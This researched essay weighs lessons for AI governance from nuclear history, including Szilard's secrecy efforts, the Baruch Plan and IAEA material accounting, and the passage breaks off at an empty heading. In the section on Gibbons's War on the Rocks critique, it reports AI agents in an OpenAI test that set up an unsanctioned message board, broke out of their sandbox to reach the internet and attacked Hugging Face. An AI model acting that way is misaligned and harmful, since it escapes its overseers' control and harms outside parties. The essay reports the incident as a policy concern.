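# Do the histories of nuclear technology, climate policy and Bell Labs hold lessons for advanced AI?

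## The comparisons, and what it takes for a lesson to carry over

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has no exact precedent, so the people who build it, study it and write rules for it often reason from older cases. Three histories come up repeatedly: nuclear technology, both the bomb and the power station; climate policy, in which nearly every government has tried to restrain something nearly every economy depends on; and Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, where physicists invented the transistor. Some people who draw these comparisons want to copy an institution, while others want to convey how large a danger is or pick a model for their own conduct. Critics answer that AI is too unlike any of these cases for the history to be much of a guide.

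### Who draws the comparisons, and for what

The nuclear comparison has the largest literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. It leaves out works that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that recommend nothing, so 43 understates how common the comparison is. The works fall into four groups: the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Scholars give fairly consistent reasons for the comparison: both technologies can do great good and great harm, the harm could reach whole societies, and rival powers are competing for the lead.

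The best-known institutional version of the nuclear comparison comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In May 2023 he and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new international agency would oversee "superintelligence", their word for AI systems far more capable than even a machine with general human-level ability. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) would let the agency inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment for any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power. Projects below the threshold would be exempt. Companies would start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could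 then impose it.

Altman returned to the idea in a weaker form in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate internationally, and Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes nearly the same words. He no longer mentioned inspections, audits or thresholds. He stressed the ability to respond quickly when circumstances change, and had warned earlier in the speech that centralising the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that he has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, after the agency that regulates American nuclear power plants. That agency decides whether a reactor is safe enough to run, whereas the IAEA's inspectors look for states that cheat.

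António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, also proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, held up the agency as a guiding example without explicitly endorsing comparing AI to nuclear technology. The same article quotes Bill Gates, who in 2019 called AI and nuclear technology rare cases of technologies "that are both promising and dangerous".

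Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, uses nuclear history more personally. Bloomberg published an interview with him on 10 June 2026 as *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). In a longer transcript, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), he confirms that Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* is one of his favourite books. The interviewer, Emily Chang, asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb. He instead chose Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. He called Oppenheimer "a failure case" because he does not think larger-than-life figures who put themselves at the centre of everything will get the world through this. That remark does not propose an institution, but elsewhere in the interview he compared selling AI chips to China with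 selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, an analogy that supports a specific policy, export controls.

Elon Musk compares the size of the risks. The Bulletin quotes him as saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, and an essay carried by the news site Minval says he called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Both reports are second-hand, and they differ in wording but hardly in meaning. Even if Musk is right, a measure that worked on nuclear weapons would not necessarily work on AI, because a larger danger can respond to quite different measures.

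John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told a conference in Washington on 30 June 2026 that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". On 12 June the American government had put an export control on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to cut off access to them. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an agency report, describes the remark as a tacit defence of that hard line. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes Ratcliffe on the adoption of new technology: "We have to move fast." For Ratcliffe, the comparison supports state control over who gets the technology and is compatible with rapid adoption by the state itself.

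Nuclear weapons are one of many things people have compared to AI. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and policy, published a catalogue of 55 such analogies in 2023. Among those Hatz repeats from his list are nuclear fission, the human brain, climate change, the discovery of fire and a first meeting with aliens. The choice of analogy usually affects which policies people think of first, such as treaties and inspectors if they start from fission, or building more AI if they start from electricity. Governments do not always start from nuclear weapons. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act draws on product-safety law.

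### How companies make frontier AI

The comparisons mostly concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. The core of such a system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers called *model weights*. The weights start out random, and at that stage the network produces gibberish.

*Training* turns the random numbers into useful ones. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, computer code and other material, and the network repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers then train the network further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that are correct, such as a program that passes its tests. Because no engineer writes the resulting abilities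 in by hand, developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do, and they can miss some of its abilities.

All this takes *compute*, the computing power that specialised chips supply. A frontier training run uses many thousands of these chips in large data centres, typically for weeks or months. Amodei worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add data and compute, even when the method stays the same. So a company can, up to a point, improve its models by spending more, and the expense keeps most competitors out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are at or near the front, with a handful of American and Chinese companies behind them.

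Making a frontier model takes an industrial plant that is easy to spot, but the finished weights are a computer file that fits on ordinary storage drives. Anyone who copies or steals the file has the system, although running it still takes chips. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them and let customers send requests over the internet.

Amodei told Chang that AI is the first powerful technology to come out of the private sector without a serious role for government, and he listed nuclear weapons, the internet, GPS and cell phones as technologies that governments built or started. The contrast holds well for nuclear weapons but much less well for the work of Bell Labs, a private company's laboratory. Engineers there sketched the idea behind cell phones in 1947, the same year their colleagues built the first transistor.

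### The three histories in dates

*Nuclear technology.* Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The IAEA dates from 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The major power-station accidents were at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011).

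*Climate policy.* Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and Charles Keeling began continuous measurements of the gas in Hawaii in 1958. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and signed a framework convention in 1992. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015.

AT&T and its manufacturing company founded Bell Labs in 1925. Its physicists built the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his theory of information there in 1948. The American government sued AT&T under antitrust law in 1949 and settled in 1956 through a consent decree, a court-approved agreement under which the company accepted obligations. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T broke up in 1984.

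### How an argument from analogy works

Paul Bartha's entry on analogical reasoning in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. A source case resembles a target case in certain respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source is a piece of history, the target is AI, and the further feature is usually the success or failure of some measure.

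Plenty of bad arguments fit this form. One of Bartha's examples comes from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who in 1785 compared the Earth with the other planets. They all orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Reid thought it not unreasonable to conclude that the planets had inhabitants. The similarities he listed were all roughly right, but ten more would not have strengthened his argument much, because life depends on things he had not compared, such as liquid water and a tolerable temperature. Counting similarities is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy, and counting differences is a poor way for the same reason.

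Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed an alternative in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She sorted the properties of the two cases into three groups. The *positive analogy* contains the properties they share, the *negative analogy* contains those on which they differ, and the *neutral analogy* contains those not yet known to belong to either group. Analogies are useful because of the neutral properties, since a prediction about the target is a guess about whether it shares one of them. One of her examples compares sound with light.

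| Sound | Light | Did the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Reflection | Yes: both are waves bouncing off a surface |
| Loudness | Brightness | Yes: both grow with the size of the wave |
| Pitch | Colour | Yes: both follow the frequency |
| Travels through air | Travels through an "ether" | No: light needs no medium |

Hesse argued that such a table can be read in two directions. Each row shows a similarity between the cases, while each column shows the causes that connect one case's properties, and a good argument needs both. An echo happens because a wave meets a boundary and turns back. Light is also a wave that meets boundaries, so reflection carries over. It doesn't matter that sound consists of moving air and light of electric and magnetic fields.

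The prediction in the last row, that light needs a medium as sound does, was wrong. Sound needs a medium because it consists of air molecules pushing their neighbours. Christiaan Huygens, who argued for a wave theory of light in 1690, knew that sound dies away in a jar as the air is pumped out, while light still passes through. He concluded that some finer substance, the ether, must still fill the jar. Physicists kept the ether for two centuries. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through it in 1887 and found none, and Albert Einstein dispensed with it in 1905. In light, changing electric and magnetic fields produce each other and can cross empty space together. The likeness between sound and light was real and had led to several correct predictions, but the need for a medium depended on a mechanism that light does not have.

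### The transfer test

Policy lessons fail in the same way, and Hesse's scheme suggests how to catch them. Four things have to be settled, in this order:

1. The outcome in the source case: what happened that people now want to repeat or avoid.
2. The mechanism: what produced that outcome, step by step.
3. The transfer conditions: the facts that made the mechanism work.
4. The target: whether those facts also hold for AI.

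OpenAI's 2023 proposal is an example. The outcome is that few states have the bomb. On the proposal's implicit reading of history, part of the mechanism is that inspectors keep account of nuclear material, so a state that diverts some risks discovery. Such accounting requires a material that bomb-makers cannot do without and that inspectors can find and measure. Whether AI has an equivalent is an open question. The proposal's candidates are compute and energy use, and OpenAI thought that tracking them "could go a long way". Whether it could is a factual question about chips and data centres, and a much better one than whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons.

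The mechanism is usually the hardest thing to establish, because several plausible causes were often present together and we can't rerun history without one of them. Bell Labs, for example, had a monopoly's revenue, remarkable physicists and, from 1956, a decree governing its patents, and someone who copied the wrong cause would gain nothing. Warnings need the same scrutiny as recommendations, because failures have mechanisms too. If a treaty collapsed over a quarrel peculiar to 1946, we can learn little from its collapse about a treaty today.

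A difference between the cases matters only if the lesson's mechanism depends on it. Uranium is radioactive and computer chips are not, so inspectors could not find hidden chips with radiation detectors, but they could still count chips as they leave the factory. Amodei and the essay in Minval both contrast the bomb, which states built, with AI, which companies are building. This difference would undermine an agreement between governments if they could not bind the companies on their own soil. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could make Anthropic withdraw two models, so the difference matters less for such an agreement than it first seems. It may matter a great deal for a lesson that depends on who profits from going faster. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, also needs to be checked against each lesson separately.

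## Lessons drawn from the making of the atomic bomb, 1938 to 1951

Around the time of the Second World War, physicists realised that a weapon far more powerful than any before it was possible, and some of them tried to stop the knowledge from spreading. Several of those same physicists then helped build the weapon because they feared Germany would have it first. People who expect AI to become dangerous see an uncomfortable resemblance to AI development.

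The parallel with AI begins with a warning that experts dismissed. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to London, saw how the energy in atoms might be released. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, then four, and so on in a *chain reaction*. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the age, had just called talk of atomic power "moonshine". Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, takes the episode as a reason to discount confident dismissals by prominent scientists.

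Szilard also disagreed with his colleagues about what caution meant. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist he worked with in New York, thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen and prepare. Ord, a philosopher, noticed the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. To be careful, the engineers assumed that progress would not be faster than expected, while the safety researchers assumed that it would.

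In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily. Frisch later explained that he hadn't dropped the subject because Britain was at war, the idea was fairly obvious, and some German scientists had very probably thought of it too. A company that expects its rivals to build powerful AI anyway can use the same excuse for carrying on.

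### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard began by applying for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, and in 1936 he gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. According to Weart's 1976 *Physics Today* article, *Scientists with a secret*, he also suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent and considered secrecy alien to science.

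The discovery of fission in December 1938 made the idea of a chain reaction far easier to think of. Within about a week of the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently thought of one in uranium. Whether such a reaction was possible depended on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, and how many.

Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot, warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might have to stop publishing. But he presented the letter as background to a cable he might send. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, telling him that Columbia University was working on fission but not mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew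 Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan, and on 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing and had just sent its papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold them back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but accepted that he was in the minority and asked the journal to wait. When the French note reached New York, he concluded there was no secret left. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

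His friends then organised quickly. Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a proposal to Halban, whom he knew well. Authors would go on submitting papers to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them while friendly laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. They also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers, and the main group they still needed was the French.

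Joliot's team published the number on 22 April. Weart reconstructed their reasons from later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought that industrial power was much closer than a bomb, which was true of the only kind of bomb anyone had seriously considered by then, one containing tons of natural uranium. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees loosely connected to Columbia. If a competitor published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear energy. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission and immediately started a project in the war office.

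Philosophers call this kind of failure the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Fermi avoided it in New York by accepting a vote, but nobody in Paris had agreed to be bound by one. Conditions for a voluntary pact were otherwise nearly ideal, since Weart found only two groups in the world doing the experiment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts tens of firms and countries in AI development, so a voluntary pact on dangerous AI research would be less likely to succeed.

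AI companies, however, have a commercial motive for secrecy that physicists lacked in 1939. Physicists who withheld their results gave up credit and perhaps funding, but a company that withholds its methods protects its lead. In 2023, for example, OpenAI withheld the size and training method of its GPT-4 model. But this motive leads companies to hide whatever would help a competitor, which is not necessarily what is most dangerous.

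### The graphite results, and Grace's verdict

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish a finding about graphite. By then physicists were trying to build a reactor, in which a controlled chain reaction would run in ordinary uranium. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. The main candidates were graphite, which is cheap, and heavy water, a rare form of water. Fermi and a colleague had found that graphite works.

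German physicists also measured graphite but got the wrong answer, perhaps because their samples were impure, and gave up on it. They then depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Reactors turned out to produce plutonium, a second material for bombs, so the mistake closed off one of the two routes to a weapon unless the Germans could get enough heavy water.

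It is unclear how far Szilard set back the German programme. Ord writes that the silence "probably" forced it to rely on heavy water, but he adds in a footnote that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Perhaps a paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to overlook. But the programme also had other handicaps. About half of Germany's nuclear physicists cited before 1933 had emigrated, and those who stayed ran most of their reactor experiments with an inefficient arrangement of the uranium.

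Katja Grace, working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, studied whether Szilard had foreseen a disruptive technology years ahead and acted successfully to reduce the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and warns that nobody had independently vetted them. She found that his predictions were good but his patent was useless, because it neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His other secrecy efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (judged by the odds rather than the outcome). The Germans were so far behind for unrelated reasons that this may not have made much difference.

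The summary largely ends its account of Szilard's effort with Joliot's refusal, which seems too early. The silence on graphite came a year later, and Weart dates fairly complete self-censorship among physicists to more than a year after the spring of 1939. In a later example, described in the review journal Inference, the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war. Secrecy worked better once the war had started and the result was a careful measurement or a new element, rather than an idea like the chain reaction, which several people could have in the same week.

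Hatz reads Grace as finding that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. Amodei has said he identifies with Szilard, who on this reading is a better example of foresight than of control. In 1939 Szilard urged physicists to keep quiet, but he also drafted the August letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that told President Roosevelt a bomb might be possible.

### The race with Germany

The letter got Szilard a committee but little else. Over the next three years the American programme spent about $15 million. Then Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why the Americans had ignored a British report on the bomb. He discovered that the committee's head had filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. Oliphant and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence pushed for action in Washington, and spending over the following three years was more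 than a hundred times higher. Grace likewise doubts that the committee caused the later acceleration.

Germany discontinued its bomb programme in 1942, just as the American one was growing, which left the Americans with almost no rival. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States did so little spying on the German bomb programme before the Normandy landings, since they had started their own largely out of fear of Germany. Their ignorance fed new fears, and by mid-1943 leading American physicists were worried enough that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material to begin theoretical work on such a weapon themselves.

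More information about a rival's progress can speed up a race instead of calming it. Ord argues that if the Germans had known in 1942 how the American programme was going, they would very likely have expanded theirs. People speed up when they learn that a rival is close and slow down when they learn that it is far behind.

Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord still thinks the race was reasonable on the evidence of the time, although it increased the chance of a German bomb. That seems right for the decision to start, but the decision to continue is harder to defend on the same ground. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no prospect of building a bomb, and almost none of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.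 People who justify fast AI development by a rival's progress need good evidence about the rival, and they should be able to say what they would do if that rival dropped out.

### Soviet spies, and when to do the safety work

The Manhattan Project replaced Szilard's gentlemen's agreement with military security and put its main weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert, but Soviet spies still got in. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British team in 1944 and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied information on the explosive charges that compress its core. John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary in London, had already sent Moscow a summary of the British research in September 1941, at about the time American scientists received it. One Soviet estimate put all the stolen material at 10,000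 typewritten pages. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

Efforts to keep secrets could themselves reveal information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists' names were disappearing from American journals and realised that a bomb project must be under way. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account meant to establish what scientists could now discuss and what they could not. The first edition included a sentence on *reactor poisoning*, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. The second edition omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem mattered. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb would work at all. An AI company similarly reveals that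 an ability is possible whenever it releases a system that has it for the first time.

Ord concludes that research on AI safety has to proceed alongside research on making AI more capable. Some people have suggested making AI more powerful first and working out safety and control just before it reaches general intelligence. If a leading group tried this with security as good as that of Los Alamos, it would have almost no time for safety work before rivals caught up, because key ideas leaked from the British and American bomb programmes within roughly two months to two years.

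He admits that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, helped by well-placed communist sympathisers, and that he is guessing when he expects similar spying in future. Turning leaked ideas into a weapon also takes time. The Soviet Union had 10,000 pages from its spies, but it still had to find uranium and build the plants, and it tested a bomb four years after the United States. All the scientific work on the Manhattan Project made up only 8% of the cost. A shortage of chips could similarly hold back an AI developer that had stolen a rival's methods. But a thief who copies the model weights gets the finished system, and Hatz reports that researchers who study computing controls see no direct nuclear parallel to that risk.

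Ord's conclusion still holds despite the gap. Even a four-year lead is enough only if the safety work takes less than four years, and nobody knows how long it will take. How closely AI developers follow one another affects how urgent his advice is more than whether it is right.

Secrecy also weakened the project's safety checks. In the summer of 1942 Teller worried that the heat of a bomb might start a reaction in the air that would spread around the world. His colleagues correctly calculated that this was impossible, but they badly wanted the bomb, and no outsider reviewed their calculation. Ord compares this with the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion. The bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. He suggests that the wartime project could have assigned one team to argue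 against going ahead and another to redo the analysis independently. This lesson carries over to AI more easily than most, because it applies wherever people with a stake in the answer check their own work in private.

### The plan for international ownership

Bohr wanted to prevent an arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner before anyone used the weapon. Roosevelt was interested and sent him to Churchill, who rejected the idea out of hand. With hindsight, the proposal risked little because Soviet spies were already inside the project, but it might not have prevented the Cold War.

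After Hiroshima such ideas briefly became official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. A State Department committee and a group of consultants, with Oppenheimer as the leading mind, wrote the most fully developed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They reasoned that a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. If nations owned such plants, inspectors would have to judge the owners' intentions, and people who only inspected would probably know less about the technology than the people they were watching.

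So the report proposed ownership by an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onward and run every dangerous plant. Nations would keep the safer uses, such as research with small quantities. The authority would also do its own research, which would attract good scientists and help it keep up with new dangers. Inspectors would no longer need to judge intentions, because a uranium mine or enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation in itself. The authority would spread its plants over several countries, and if a government seized the ones on its soil, other countries would know and have time to respond before it had bombs. Once the system was in place, the United States would give up its weapons. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and American-Soviet cooperation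 rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch added a demand for swift and certain punishment of violators, which the great powers could not veto in the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The American plan put controls first, but the Soviet Union wanted to outlaw and destroy the existing bombs, all of them American, before agreeing on controls. At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued until the Soviet test of 1949 made them pointless.

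According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. In a 2025 study for RAND, an American policy research institute, Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on fairness. They conclude, also according to Hatz, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see any AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable.

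Others draw different lessons from the same failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The history doesn't show which of them is right, because Stalin might have refused even a fair plan. But the RAND explanation fits the actual quarrel best. Under Baruch's terms the Soviet Union had to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs. Spying made the bargain worse for Moscow, since Baruch was asking it to forgo a weapon whose design Fuchs had already delivered. An AI treaty that let the leading country keep its best systems while everyone else opened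 their data centres to inspectors would invite the same refusal.

Some scholars want to revive international ownership. Hatz cites Emery-Xu and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that new technologies may demand control on the scale of the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal, while acknowledging how much sovereignty states would have to give up. The proposal's best feature, making unauthorised possession the offence, could in principle apply to very large AI data centres. But an authority could have owned all uranium in 1946 without taking over anyone's industry, because uranium had few civilian uses, whereas advanced chips already have many ordinary commercial ones. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology therefore does apply to ownership, though less strongly if the authority owned only the largest training centres.

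The Baruch Plan was popular at first, but Zaidi and Dafoe do not take that as proof that governments were ready for it. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they describe support for radical schemes as potentially "tenuous and cynical". They think such schemes are considered when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics already feels broken. BlueDot Impact's compilation, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, notes that the world in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas the harms of a future technology may not be visible before governments try to control it.

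### One history that nobody can rerun

These authors acknowledge that a single history can prove little. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe point to the problem of having only one case and to possible biases in the historical record. Ord notes that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and that even an identical situation might turn out differently a second time. He treats the bomb as a source of hints, warns against fitting expectations too closely to it, and recommends studying radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome as well. He also concedes that his list of influential individuals favours people whose actions happened to matter. Szilard's example is therefore weak evidence of what one determined person can do, since other determined people left no trace.

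Ord has a partial answer to the single-case problem. Five powers worked on the bomb during the war (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan), so he can compare what each got right and wrong. The five programs were not all independent, however. British scientists explained to the Americans why their first idea for a uranium bomb would fizzle, the Americans corrected Britain's graphite error, and the Soviets took what they could from both. Still, the comparison gives the technical lessons a firmer basis than the diplomatic ones, because governments tried only once to put the bomb under international ownership.

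### A Manhattan Project for AI

American officials have recently treated this history as a model to copy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to advanced AI. Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, described that race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons cites both in a September 2026 critique in War on the Rocks, a national-security website. The critique covers three parts of the nuclear comparison: who decides, how securely states keep the weapons, and the idea of a Manhattan Project.

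An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Gibbons compares this power to that of AI company heads, who decide on their own to release systems that other people could use to harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer to investors. This contrast is useful but a little overstated, because the government can also check AI companies, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to cut off access to two models. There is still no settled procedure for deciding when the government will step in.

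The second part concerns *surety*, the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Armies guard warheads, and technical locks prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their product quickly and widely. Gibbons's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in a sealed computing environment. The agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help with their task. Locks and guards are only part of the answer for AI, because nuclear surety mostly means keeping people away from an object that cannot move by itself, while OpenAI had to contain software that was trying to get out. Gibbons calls for stricter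 test environments and says that protecting the public may require delaying the release of more capable models.

Gibbons's discussion of the Manhattan Project starts from Einstein's regret at signing the letter to Roosevelt. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A programme dedicated to racing would reduce that time.

The case for copying the project also depends on what made it work. In the 1940s only a government would have paid for something so large and uncertain. At its peak in 1944 the programme took about 0.4% of American national income, and it pursued several routes to a bomb in parallel because time was scarcer than money. Private companies already build frontier AI at their own expense, so AI has less need of federal money than the bomb did. A state project could add tighter security, but the secrets the Soviets obtained from Los Alamos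 suggest that this would help without preventing every leak.

It could also move decisions from company heads to elected officials, which would answer Gibbons's first complaint. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for this. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, told the atomic scientists not to consider or even discuss policy, which Ord thinks was a large mistake. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others on the project petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first telling it the full surrender terms and giving it a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

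## Lessons drawn from nuclear inspection and non-proliferation

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for a much more modest system in which countries kept their own reactors and fuel plants, and the IAEA sent inspectors to check their records of nuclear material. People who ask for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean a similar system, in which companies keep their data centres and somebody counts the chips. Knowing how inspectors count uranium and what they have missed helps in judging whether that could work.

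### Counting uranium and plutonium

The IAEA's checks, called *safeguards*, concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of the right kind is the hardest step in making a bomb. Designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. But a country with nuclear power stations has a legitimate reason to own both metals, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel, by raising its share of uranium-235, can also enrich it for weapons.

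A government in the system declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and makes the operators keep accounts. The opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals what should be there. Inspectors then measure what is there, and the difference is called the *material unaccounted for*.

Much of the measuring is basic work, such as counting items and tipping cans to test their weight. Inspectors take quick readings from many containers to detect whether someone has emptied a few, and precise readings from a random sample to detect whether someone has taken a little from many. They seal stored material and point cameras at it so that the last count remains valid if nobody has touched the material since. They also compare each building with its declared floor plan, because a plant's layout can make cheating easier to hide.

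The IAEA judges missing material against a *significant quantity*, roughly what a country would need for one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors try to visit often enough to discover a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon, usually every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. Baker reports that critics consider the quantities too high and think a bomb-maker could build a weapon with between an eighth and a half as much.

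Nuclear material accounts don't balance exactly even when the operator is honest. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors have to make up for this uncertainty with seals, cameras and frequent visits.

### Iraq's secret programme

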